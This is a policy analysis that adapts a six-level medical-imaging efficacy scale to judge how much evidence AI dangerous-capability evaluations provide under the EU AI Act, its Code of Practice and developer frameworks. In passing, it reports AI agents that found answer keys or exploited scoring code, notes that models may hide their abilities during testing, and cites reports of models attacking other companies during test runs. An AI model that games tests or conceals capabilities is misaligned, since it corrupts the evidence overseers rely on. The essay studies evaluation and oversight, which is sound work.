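# What level of evidence frontier AI rules and developer safety frameworks require from evaluations

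## Assigning a level of evidence to a rule

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to run these tests. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they test for severe risks and respond to the results. Developers describe the tests in a model report, often titled "system card". The most important part of the report usually amounts to one claim, that the model scored below the threshold and the risk is therefore acceptable.

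Anyone who writes that sentence makes at least four claims. The first is that the test ran properly and a second run would give about the same score. The second is that a model with a score that low lacks the ability in question. The third is that, without that ability, the model adds little to existing dangers. The fourth is that the remaining danger is small enough to accept, presumably because somebody weighed it against something else. The score supports the first claim, and the writer infers the other three with the word "so". How much of that inference a developer has to support, and with what evidence, depends on the wording of the law or framework.

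### Tests and thresholds

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that a computer runs and scores. In red-teaming, people try by hand to draw dangerous knowledge or behaviour out of the model. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model, often by randomly splitting them into two groups. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, list all three among current methods and treat the results as a proxy for how a model could behave in the world. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the data do not always show.

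A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a framework or rule requires further safeguards, and it is usually described in words rather than as a number. For biology and chemistry, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's High threshold as "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known threats. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", and in November 2025 the company assessed its Gemini 3 Pro model as not reaching it. Taken literally, that is a finding about how many people would get hurt, which no benchmark measures. The developer therefore has to choose a score to represent the threshold, and "below the threshold" can then mean either that the model scored below that number or that it doesn't meet the threshold as written.

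### Six levels, from a scanner to society

Radiologists faced the same problem in the 1970s, when American hospitals were buying computed tomography scanners faster than anyone could show that patients benefited. Many steps separate a scan from a patient's recovery, and *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (Fryback and Thornbury, 1991) groups them into six levels.

Suppose a doctor orders an MRI scan for a previously healthy 42-year-old with two weeks of ordinary low back pain. Level 1, technical efficacy, is whether the machine produces a clear image. Level 2, diagnostic accuracy, is whether a radiologist reading such images correctly separates patients who have, for example, a damaged disc from those who do not. Level 3 is whether the scan changes the doctor's view of what is causing the pain, and level 4 is whether it changes the treatment she chooses. Level 5 is whether the patient ends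 up better off than without the scan, and level 6 is whether the gains across all such patients justify what society spends on scanning them.

The patient comes from a joint statement by six radiology societies, *Radiology in the era of value-based healthcare*. The societies accept that a high-quality scan succeeds at levels 1 and 2, but suggest that it may do less good than an average-quality head scan for a painter who has fallen off a ladder. Choosing Wisely guidance, reproduced in slides from the PAINWeek conference, more directly addresses levels 5 and 6. It says that when there are no warning signs of something serious, imaging the lower spine in the first six weeks raises costs and does not improve outcomes. Conference slides are a weak source for a clinical claim, but the radiologists' statement lends it some support.

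Fryback and Thornbury wrote that success at each lower level is "necessary, but not sufficient" for success at higher levels. The "not sufficient" part has held up well. According to *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology*, imaging research rarely gets past levels 1 and 2, and researchers assume, often wrongly, that patients benefit from an accurate test.

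The "necessary" half of the claim is less well supported. Lijmer, Leeflang and Bossuyt (2009), in *Proposals for a Phased Evaluation of Medical Tests*, compared 19 such schemes and concluded that the levels are useful for classifying studies but poorly suited to deciding the order in which to run them. A trial can show that a test improves patients' outcomes even if no one has first measured how it affects doctors' thinking. That effect is also hard to measure. In 1972 and 1973, a University of Michigan team recorded doctors' diagnoses, and how sure they were of them, before and after an X-ray examination of the urinary tract. The team had also hoped to see how the X-ray changed treatment, but the doctors balked at writing a treatment plan before the patient had been X-rayed.

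Lijmer and colleagues also note that accuracy can be enough when the condition is well defined and an effective treatment is available for people who test positive. In that case, a level 2 study supports a level 5 conclusion because other evidence already covers the steps between. A linking argument is the stated reasoning that justifies drawing the higher-level conclusion from the lower-level study.

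Other fields have also used the scale. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* adapts it to commercial software that reads scans, where typical measures are reproducibility and error rate at level 1 and sensitivity and specificity at level 2. In tests of dangerous capabilities, the model corresponds to the patient, the developer or regulator to the doctor, and safeguards or a delayed release to the treatment.

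| Level | Question for an AI evaluation | Name |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical efficacy | Did the evaluation run as intended, and would it give the same result again? | Technical-level evidence |
| 2. Diagnostic accuracy | Does the score correctly separate models that have the capability from models that lack it? | Accuracy-level evidence |
| 3. Diagnostic thinking | Does the result change what the developer or regulator believes about the model? | Decision-level evidence |
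| 4. Therapeutic efficacy | Does the developer or regulator then do something different, such as adding safeguards or holding back a release? | Decision-level evidence |
| 5. Patient outcome | Do fewer people come to harm than if nobody had run the test? | Outcome-level evidence |
| 6. Societal efficacy | Is the reduction in harm worth what the testing, delays and restrictions cost society? | Outcome-level evidence |

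The medical analogy fails in one important respect. A developer, unlike a doctor, has a stake in a clean result, because it owns the model, pays for the evaluation, and sells the model if it passes. The people at levels 5 and 6 are mostly third parties who never see the result.

Even level 1 takes work. Paskov and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same science benchmark, with the same style of prompt, gave noisy results over ten runs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) catalogues cases where an AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools) got the right answer by finding the answer key or exploiting a flaw in the scoring code. Those tests did not run as intended. Fixing all these problems still does not get a test to level 2. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can give the same score every time while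 systematically missing much of what it is supposed to measure.

### Accuracy, and the missing reference standard

Accuracy at level 2 has two halves. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test catches, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly clears:

sensitivity = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

specificity = true negatives ÷ (true negatives + false positives)

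For a dangerous-capability test, a model that has the capability is a true positive if the test flags it and a false negative if the test does not.

It is easy to score well on either sensitivity or specificity at the expense of the other. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) demonstrates this with R-Judge, a benchmark in which models read 571 records of AI agents at work and judge whether each is safe. The benchmark labels 52.7% of the records unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. On the benchmark's usual score, F1 (which combines sensitivity with the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right), it gets 2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527, or 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models compared, all of which could tell safe from unsafe to some degree.

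Anyone can spot that trick because R-Judge comes with labels. The labels are a reference standard, meaning an independent measure of the truth against which to judge a test's accuracy. In medicine, the reference standard might be a tissue sample examined under a microscope. Many dangerous capabilities have no reference standard. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that researchers cannot observe whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with an AI's help, so they instead check whether a model can help an amateur pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen.

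Historical data does not fill this gap. Anterola and colleagues put the modern base rate of successful sophisticated biological attacks at effectively zero, so researchers have to estimate how a hypothetical attacker would fare at each step. Cyber attacks are better documented, through breach reports and tests against real targets. Even so, the best public measure they found, a simulated corporate network that a model must take over in 32 steps, is not a direct estimate of success in real crime. A task's design can also narrow what it measures. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) notes that a task built around an already discovered software flaw shows whether a model can use known flaws, but not whether it can discover new ones.

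Uplift studies in real laboratories are so far a weak reference standard, though they seem the natural substitute because participants attempt something close to the real task. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes that such measurement is possible but predicts that most studies of this kind will be too small to have real statistical power. The problem extends well beyond biology. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes safety benchmarks as a "proxy-of-a-proxy" because they reduce an abstract idea of safety to a set of prompts, and then reduce the prompts to a number that nobody has calibrated against real-world events. Only 38% of the benchmarks it surveyed ground their definitions in an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard.

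Sometimes the condition is unclear. Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes the company's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Developers cannot know a test's sensitivity when they find the condition it tests for hard to recognise.

How much a low score lowers the chance that a model has a dangerous capability depends on the test's sensitivity. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance is 20% before testing and the test's specificity is 0.9. If its sensitivity is 0.95, a low score cuts the chance to about 1.4%. If its sensitivity is 0.5, the chance is still about 12%. The benchmark score could be the same in both cases, and without a reference standard the developer does not know which calculation applies.

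Developers can try to make up for the gap with an argument. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting these tests, gives an example passage in which a developer commits in advance to treating a score below 60% on a laboratory troubleshooting test as strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill. The questions are multiple-choice and easier than real laboratory work, and a science undergraduate scores 60%, so a model that scores lower is very unlikely to be able to do the real work. A score above 60% is only minor evidence of danger, and further tests are then needed. This is a "rule-out" test, and the reasoning behind it is a decent linking argument. It doesn't require measuring the test's sensitivity, as long as the test really is easier than the dangerous task.

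A claim about the limits of a model's capability requires the model to have done its best in testing. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A score records only one performance, which may fall short of what the model can do. Elicitation, which uses tools, prompts, fine-tuning and computing time to draw out a model's full ability, is meant to close that gap, but nobody can be sure that it has. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise reports that it is difficult to show with high confidence that a system cannot do a dangerous task, because results shift with the prompt and the examples. One success can show that a model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that the model was poorly prompted.

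### Two questions about the same test

So far "evidence" has covered two things that are easy to run together. One is how dangerous the model is. The other is what anybody gains by testing it. For a given kind of harm they look like this:

danger of the model = expected harm with the model in use − expected harm without it

value of the test = expected harm if nobody runs it − expected harm if somebody runs it and acts on the result

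Anterola and colleagues estimate the first quantity for cyber attacks. For each type of attack, they multiply the yearly number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, both with and without AI, then add up the differences. That sum does not depend on whether a developer tests its model. The second quantity is zero whenever the developer would act the same way whatever the test result, even if the model is extremely dangerous and the test is extremely good at detecting the danger.

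A developer can also act when the evidence that a model is dangerous is inconclusive. OpenAI said that it did not have "definitive evidence" that GPT-5 met its High threshold in biology, but it treated the model as High as a precaution.

The six levels apply to the second question, and range from the machine that runs a test to the people the test is meant to protect. The four-tier ranking in *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, fits the first question better. It ranks evidence that AI makes biological attacks more likely.

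The bottom tier is theory, which consists of expert interviews, forecasts and lessons from failed weapons programmes. Evaluations come next. SecureBio defends them as cheap and repeatable but says the link between their scores and potential for harm is poorly understood. Uplift studies with people in real laboratories rank above evaluations. They are more persuasive but can mislead if poorly designed; a study with the wrong participants or too short a trial may find no effect because it could not have detected one. Actual incidents and near misses are the top tier. Even these can leave doubt, because investigators would have to show that the attacker could not have succeeded without AI.

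The two scales connect in one case. If researchers ran a benchmark on several models that had also been through good uplift studies, and the scores correlated with the uplift, there would be accuracy-level evidence for the benchmark. SecureBio calls such measures "correlates of uplift" and wants more of them. A high tier does not imply a high level, however. An attack carried out with a model's help would be top-tier evidence that the model was dangerous, but it would not be evidence that testing reduces harm. If the model had passed its tests, the attack would be evidence against those tests.

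### Reading a clause

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, gives three questions for checking claims about AI capabilities: what the claim is, what was tested, and whether the two match. Rules need a longer list of questions, because a rule also has, or should have, someone to judge compliance and a penalty for breaking it.

1. What is the verb? "Test" demands less than "estimate", and "estimate" less than "justify". "Ensure" demands the most.
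2. What is the verb's object? A capability is a property of the model. Risk is a forecast about the world, and harm is something that happens in it.
3. What is the least evidence the clause names? Look for a type of test, a minimum score, a comparison group or a required confidence. Often there is nothing.
4. Who judges whether the evidence is enough? The answer can change the standard. *Beyond Accuracy*, on tests for infectious disease, notes that data submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration concentrate on levels 1 and 2, and that the same data may not satisfy the insurers who decide whether to pay for the test.
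5. What follows if the evidence is missing? The release might stop, or a regulator might impose a fine. If nothing follows, the demand is closer to a request.

Each clause gets two levels, based on the answers. The first is the level of the claim. A duty to test a model is a level 1 claim, and a duty to determine whether it has a capability is level 2. Clauses that make a release or a safeguard depend on results reach levels 3 and 4. A promise to prevent harm, or to keep risk acceptable, is level 5, and weighing benefits against drawbacks for society is level 6. Risk is harder to classify. Where a clause requires only an estimate of the risk, level 2 is the fairest reading, but an argument linking capability to risk is still needed.

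The second is the level of evidence required, which is the least evidence a developer could provide and still comply. If the clause names no evidence, the level is "none", even if a conscientious developer would provide some.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are a voluntary agreement that sixteen companies signed in 2024 around the AI summit in Seoul. Signatories agree to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable", and to assess whether a model has breached them. The commitment is to "assess" severe risk, so the claim is at level 2. As evidence, signatories will consider results from internal and external evaluations "as appropriate". Any evaluation that ran properly would satisfy this, so the required evidence is at level 1 at most. Each company is its own judge, and because the agreement is voluntary, it faces no legal penalty for poor evidence. The required evidence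 is one level below the claim, and the argument from capability to risk is missing.

The gap between claim and evidence is wider in the sentence about the low score. "The risk is acceptable" is a level 5 claim, and an unsupported score is level 1 evidence. The levels are ranks, so a gap of four is not four times as bad as a gap of one, and a gap of any size can be defensible if someone has written down the argument linking the evidence to the claim. By the standard that Lijmer and colleagues set for medical tests, accuracy-level evidence could support a claim about harm if the rule defined the capability precisely and the safeguard it triggered were already known to work.

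## Reading the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Most of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, covers particular uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applicants. A shorter part covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. That part places the heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The Act says only a few lines about how developers must evaluate these models, and a voluntary Code of Practice supplies the detail.

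### The text of the Act

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities and whose impact on the EU market is significant and can spread at scale through the businesses and people who use the model. Because the first definition only compares models with each other, a developer could establish that its model has high-impact capabilities without learning whether the model is dangerous.

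Under Article 51, a model falls into the systemic-risk class if technical tools such as benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities. The European Commission can also designate a model using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, benchmark results and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Training compute is not on the six-level scale because it is an input rather than a test result.

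A crude filter that catches too many models is defensible for this purpose, because a dangerous model left out of the class escapes the duties altogether, while a harmless one included in it just has to be assessed by its developer. This argument has a limit. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that covers these models, assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would have to follow it. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the compute threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold.

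Article 55(1) sets out the duties. Point (a) requires developers to evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, and to carry out and document adversarial testing, such as red-teaming. A developer that runs good tests properly and documents them has complied, whatever the model scores, so the claim and the evidence are both at level 1.

Point (b) requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A claim to have assessed a risk is level 2, but a claim to have mitigated one is level 5, because it means that people are less likely to come to harm. The Act doesn't specify a type of test, minimum score, comparison group or level of confidence for either claim. The stated purpose of the testing in point (a) is to identify and mitigate systemic risk, but the Act doesn't specify how good the tests must be before a developer can rely on them for point (b).

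Annex XI also requires developers to document how they evaluated the model, including their criteria, metrics and results, and how they looked for its limitations. A developer could meet this requirement with poor evidence, as long as it described that evidence fully. The Act does not require an outside tester either. The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models* quotes recital 114, which allows "internal or independent external testing" as appropriate.

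### The Code's standing, and enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, after independent experts spent nine months drafting it. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are open to every developer of a general-purpose model. The Commission describes the safety chapter as relevant only to the small number of developers with duties under Article 55. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called that chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models.

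Signing the Code is optional. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers may show compliance by other appropriate means, and Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice* states that following the Code does not guarantee compliance. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. A company can also sign only part of the Code. In July 2025 xAI announced that it would sign only the safety chapter, and Meta announced that it would not sign at all.

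The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Its main powers are to demand documents (Article 91), run its own evaluations (Article 92) and request corrective measures (Article 93), according to Martino Lena (2026) in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

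Article 92 matters most for the level of evidence because it lets someone other than the developer check a result. Three months before enforcement began, the Commission had no such power in practice. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no agreement on access.

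The AI Office began by sending formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Mondaq describes one set of requests about security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release, and another, sent to more than 30 companies, about training data and copyright. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after both admitted that their models had attacked other companies during test runs. A request is a preliminary step and doesn't establish that anyone broke the law.

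The Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as lead scientific adviser, to work with a panel of 60 independent experts on model risks and testing standards, according to Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live*. For now, though, a developer would look to the Code to find out what the Office expects. Mondaq's *Generally Speaking*, on the Commission's 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models, points out that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but that the Office is the only body enforcing these duties.

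### Grading the Code's main clauses

The table applies the two grades, level of claim and level of evidence, to the provisions that matter most.

| Provision | What the developer must do | Level of the claim | Least evidence that would comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure 3.2, with Appendix 3 | Evaluate the model's capabilities and behaviour | 2 | Level 1, plus an account of how the test differs from real use |
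| Measures 3.3 and 3.4 | Model the risk, then estimate the probability and severity of harm | 2 | The same tests and a risk model; the estimate can be a single word |
| Measure 4.1 | Justify how risk tiers ensure that risk is acceptable | 5 | Measurable capability tiers, a safety margin and a written argument |
| Measure 4.2 | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable | 4 | The developer's own determination under Measure 4.1 |
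| Measure 7.2 | Justify to the AI Office why the risk is acceptable | 5 | A detailed written argument and a description of the decision |
| Appendix 2 | Show that a model is as safe as an earlier one | 5 | Benchmark comparisons and no known reason for concern |

Measure 3.2 of the Commission's chapter commits signatories to "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations of a model's capabilities, propensities (what it tends to do), affordances (such as the tools it can use) "and/or" effects. Because of the "and/or", a developer can study capabilities without studying effects. The measure lists question-and-answer sets, benchmarks, red-teaming, simulations and human uplift studies among its example methods, without ranking them. SecureBio, by contrast, ranks uplift studies in real laboratories a full tier above benchmarks as evidence of biological risk.

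A developer still can't just use the easiest method on the list. The methods must be appropriate for the model and the risk, and they must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which a fixed set of questions can't provide. A fair argument against ranking the methods is that uplift studies suit bioweapons but not a model that escapes human control without an attacker's help. The chapter also gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations, and it would be hard to recruit, train and test novices in a laboratory in that time.

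The glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, going beyond best practice, and defines best practice as whatever the developers of these models accept as best. The standard is therefore relative: if nobody has a bioweapons test of known sensitivity, the best test of unknown sensitivity is state of the art, and a developer that runs it well has complied.

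Under an exception in the first recital, a developer may use a less advanced method if it can "conclusively" rule out the risk. The rule-out test in STREAM works this way. Here the chapter allows a less advanced test because of what the result would prove, which is a better reason than the test being customary.

### From a score to an estimate of harm

Measure 3.3 requires a risk model, which sets out the steps by which a model's abilities could lead to harm. Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of the probability and severity of that harm. Signatories must therefore supply the argument from capability to risk that the Seoul commitments leave out.

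A developer's risk estimates may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. The chapter's examples include a score of "moderate" and a pairing of "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high". A rating like this is difficult to check. If "unlikely" means a 1% to 10% chance a year and "high" means €1 billion to €10 billion of damage, the expected loss is anywhere from €10 million to €1 billion a year. Two developers could therefore correctly give the same rating to risks that differ by up to a hundredfold in expected loss.

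Requiring developers to give numbers could make things worse if they invented a probability and the AI Office mistook it for a measurement. It would be fairer to require a range for each qualitative term, so that later evidence could contradict it. The examples include a quantitative matrix with a percentage range and a range of damage in euros, but developers don't have to use it.

One reporting duty comes closer to estimating harm. Measure 7.3 requires the developer's report to compare the systemic risk when safeguards are in place with the risk from the fully elicited model. If the estimates are sound, the difference between them predicts how much harm the safeguards prevent, but it is still a prediction based on the same tests and risk model.

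### Tiers, margins and the decision to proceed

The Code's largest claim is in Measure 4.1. For each risk, a signatory must define measurable tiers in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The definitions may also include propensities or risk estimates. The signatory must then justify how using these tiers "ensures" that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.

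"Ensure" is the most demanding verb in the procedure for reading a clause. It is three levels above a capability tier, which is a level 2 instrument, but the developer has to write down the argument that connects the two. By the standard of Lijmer and colleagues, that argument needs a well-defined condition and a treatment that works. The chapter requires measurable tiers, which define the condition. For the treatment, Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and Appendix 3.3 requires developers to test them at a depth that depends on how much the acceptance decision relies on them. A developer that calls a model safe because of its filters therefore needs better evidence about the filters than one that calls it safe because it can't do much.

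However, each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies could reach opposite conclusions from the same risk estimate and both comply.

The safety margin must account for three kinds of uncertainty: changes in the source of the risk, such as a model that improves after its assessment; errors in the assessment; and safeguards that people get around. The chapter requires the margin to be appropriate but doesn't specify its size. For example, if a tier begins at 60% on some test, and a developer's outside testers have in the past drawn out up to 10 points more than its own staff could, a margin based on that record would treat any score above 50% as having reached the tier. The measure lists the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as a consideration, which would give developers an incentive to check whether their old "below the threshold" findings held up.

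Some developers would also like to count only the risk that their model adds to what is already available elsewhere. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* describes newer guidance on this from the AI Office, which met the Code's signatories in July 2026 and published a report of the meeting on 3 August. According to the magazine, developers may rely on such "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence and procedures. Without this restriction, each developer could argue that its model adds little risk because other developers' models are already available.

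Under Measure 4.2, signatories will proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined the risk to be acceptable. If it isn't, or soon won't be, they must withhold or restrict the release, withdraw the model or add safeguards, and then repeat the assessment before proceeding. This is a clear decision-level commitment, but the condition for release is a determination made by the company that sells the model.

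### What the AI Office gets to see

The AI Office checks that determination through the Model Report, which signatories submit to it. Measure 7.2 of the chapter requires the report to include a detailed justification of why the risk is acceptable, including the safety margins, a description of how the company decided to proceed, and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The last item is the most useful because it gives the Office something to watch for. For example, a developer might write that the justification "holds as long as users can't fine-tune the model." If such a condition comes about, Measure 7.6 requires an updated report.

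Developers must provide all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risk, explain how they ran and scored the tests, and compare scores with human scores where applicable. They must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the Office asks. Five samples are enough to catch a test that is broken throughout, but too few to show how often something goes wrong. If a scoring flaw affected one run in ten, there would be a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of the five samples contained it.

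The timing requirements are weaker. The Office normally gets access to the report by the time the model goes on the market, but the release doesn't have to wait for its approval. If the Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it provides an interim report without delay. The interim report has to contain the justification in Measure 7.2 but not the test results in Measure 7.3. The public could therefore be using a model for about three weeks while the Office has the argument that it is safe but little of the evidence.

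Martino Lena argues that the system as a whole doesn't show the Office how developers choose what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. She says developers don't have to disclose these as decisions, and she proposes a public taxonomy that would make them visible without dictating them. She is right that the Act doesn't require this disclosure, but her criticism is less convincing for signatories. Measure 10.1 requires them to keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessments and their reasons for relying on a particular method, and to produce this information if the Office asks. However, the Office has to know to ask for it, and the public may never see it.

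### Validity, as the glossary defines it

Appendix 3 requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The chapter's glossary defines each term.

Reproducibility is the ability to get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, which is technical-level evidence. Internal validity means that results are "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting" and free from methodological faults. The suggested ways of showing it are sensible: large enough samples, repeated runs, keeping test questions out of the training data, and reading records of what the model did. Most of these checks also belong to level 1, and they would have caught the agents that found the answer key.

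The definition of external validity requires results to be suitable as "a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment", so it covers what the model does but not the consequences. A test has external validity if a model that writes working attack code in the test would also write it for a customer, whether or not the customer then does any damage. Someone could therefore satisfy all three parts of the standard without producing any evidence about harm.

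Even this limited version is hard to achieve. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, says it is very difficult to ensure that results apply much beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, says that each step from one model to a system, and then to several interacting agents, adds sources of variation.

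The glossary allows for the difficulty, perhaps too generously. A developer may show external validity by, for example, documenting the test environment, how it differs from real conditions and how diverse it is. This description is useful to a reader but doesn't measure how well the results carry over. A developer could list ten differences between its test and the real world without knowing whether any of them matters. The evidence required for Measure 3.2 therefore falls short of level 2 in the table. The definition calls for "calibrated" evaluations, but the chapter doesn't require the reference standard that calibration needs.

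The requirements for elicitation are firmer. Testers must be at least as skilled as the attackers in the risk scenario, give the model at least the tools it will have in ordinary use, and minimise the chance that it is hiding its abilities. This matters because a model can look weak if testers give it only one attempt. If it solves a task in 20% of its attempts, its chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Attackers can usually try again, so the 67% figure is often the relevant one.

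Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the elicitation disclosures of eight developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, with this part of the Code. The practices it records include five-attempt scores and flexible limits on how much text a model can generate. The comparison covers only disclosures, and a company may elicit well but report little.

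### Outside evaluators and their access

The Code requires a signatory to have qualified independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to running its own tests. The chapter defines "independent" as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. The Act leaves the choice between internal and external testing open. External testing helps to offset the developer's stake in a clean result.

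Developers can go without an external evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" under Appendix 2. The second is when they searched early for a qualified evaluator, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and still failed to appoint one. In the second case, they must count the missing evaluation as additional uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. Again, the chapter doesn't specify how much weight that uncertainty should get.

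The AI Office is trying to clarify who counts as a qualified independent external evaluator with a system that would score expertise and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026 and published its report, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, that October. Participants suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence, unsurprisingly, because evaluators depend on developers for access and sometimes for income. The Office describes the report as its current view, which may change.

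Signatories must also give external teams adequate time, information, computing power and access to the model, which can include access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Testing that version matters because a model that refuses to explain a pathogen may still know a great deal about it. After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to such versions. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days.

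The access described so far is to a model, but the Office is now considering access to the company. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published in November 2026, invites proposals on "embedded evaluation", in which independent evaluators get "employee-like access" to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. A workshop in January 2027 is due to discuss which records evaluators should see, how long they should stay, and on what grounds a developer could redact or delay their findings. Martino Lena mentions a Hungarian proposal to place EU safety teams inside the companies.

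An outside team that tests a model for four weeks can check the score and perhaps improve the elicitation, which helps at levels 1 and 2. An embedded team that can read incident records and talk to staff could also find out whether a bad result delayed a release or led to a new safeguard. At present, the Office learns this from the developer's own description in the Model Report. Evaluators who spend months inside a company may grow close to it, so the Office's list of topics includes cooling-off periods and the rotation of evaluators.

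### Appendix 2: safe because an earlier model was

Appendix 2 is the clearest test of whether the Code accepts accuracy in place of outcomes. It lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model for a given risk. The developer then doesn't need an external evaluation of that risk before release, and doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access afterwards. If the comparison holds for every identified risk, the developer also doesn't have to update the Model Report every six months or publish a summary of it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes a section on "similarly safe or safer" models in its template framework for companies following the Code (METR, 2025).

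Take a developer that put Model A on the market in May 2025 and wants to release Model B, a cheaper model, eighteen months later. The argument has two premises:

risk of B ≤ risk of A

risk of A is acceptable

If both are true, the risk of B is acceptable. The logic is fine, so everything depends on the evidence for the premises.

For the first, Appendix 2.2 of the chapter requires B to score no higher than A, within a negligible margin of error, on state-of-the-art "light-weight" benchmarks of general ability and of abilities specific to the risk. This comparison is easier to defend than a judgment of how dangerous a single model is, because the benchmark only has to rank the two models correctly. A flaw that lowers both scores equally doesn't change the ranking.

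Small benchmarks can't establish that order very precisely. Suppose that A and B each score 60% on a set of 200 questions. Treating the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference between them is

√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.049

so the 95% margin is nearly 10 percentage points either way. B could be substantially better than A and still draw level. Using the same questions for both models narrows the margin somewhat. There is a further problem if both models are near the top of the scale, since a test that everyone passes can't show which of them is more capable.

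The appendix contains several protections against these errors. B must score no higher than A on all of the relevant benchmarks, which is unlikely to happen by luck. If the models were equal and chance alone decided each of ten independent tests, B would do this on all ten about once in a thousand tries. The developer must also add a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error. On the 200-question test, that should mean B has to score well below A.

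The other conditions don't depend on scores. The developer must not foresee a materially different way for B to cause the harm. There must also be no known difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could materially increase the risk, and no other reasonable ground to think it has increased. If B scored the same as A but had weaker filters, it would not qualify. A developer using this route must still write a Model Report and justify in it how the two models meet the criteria.

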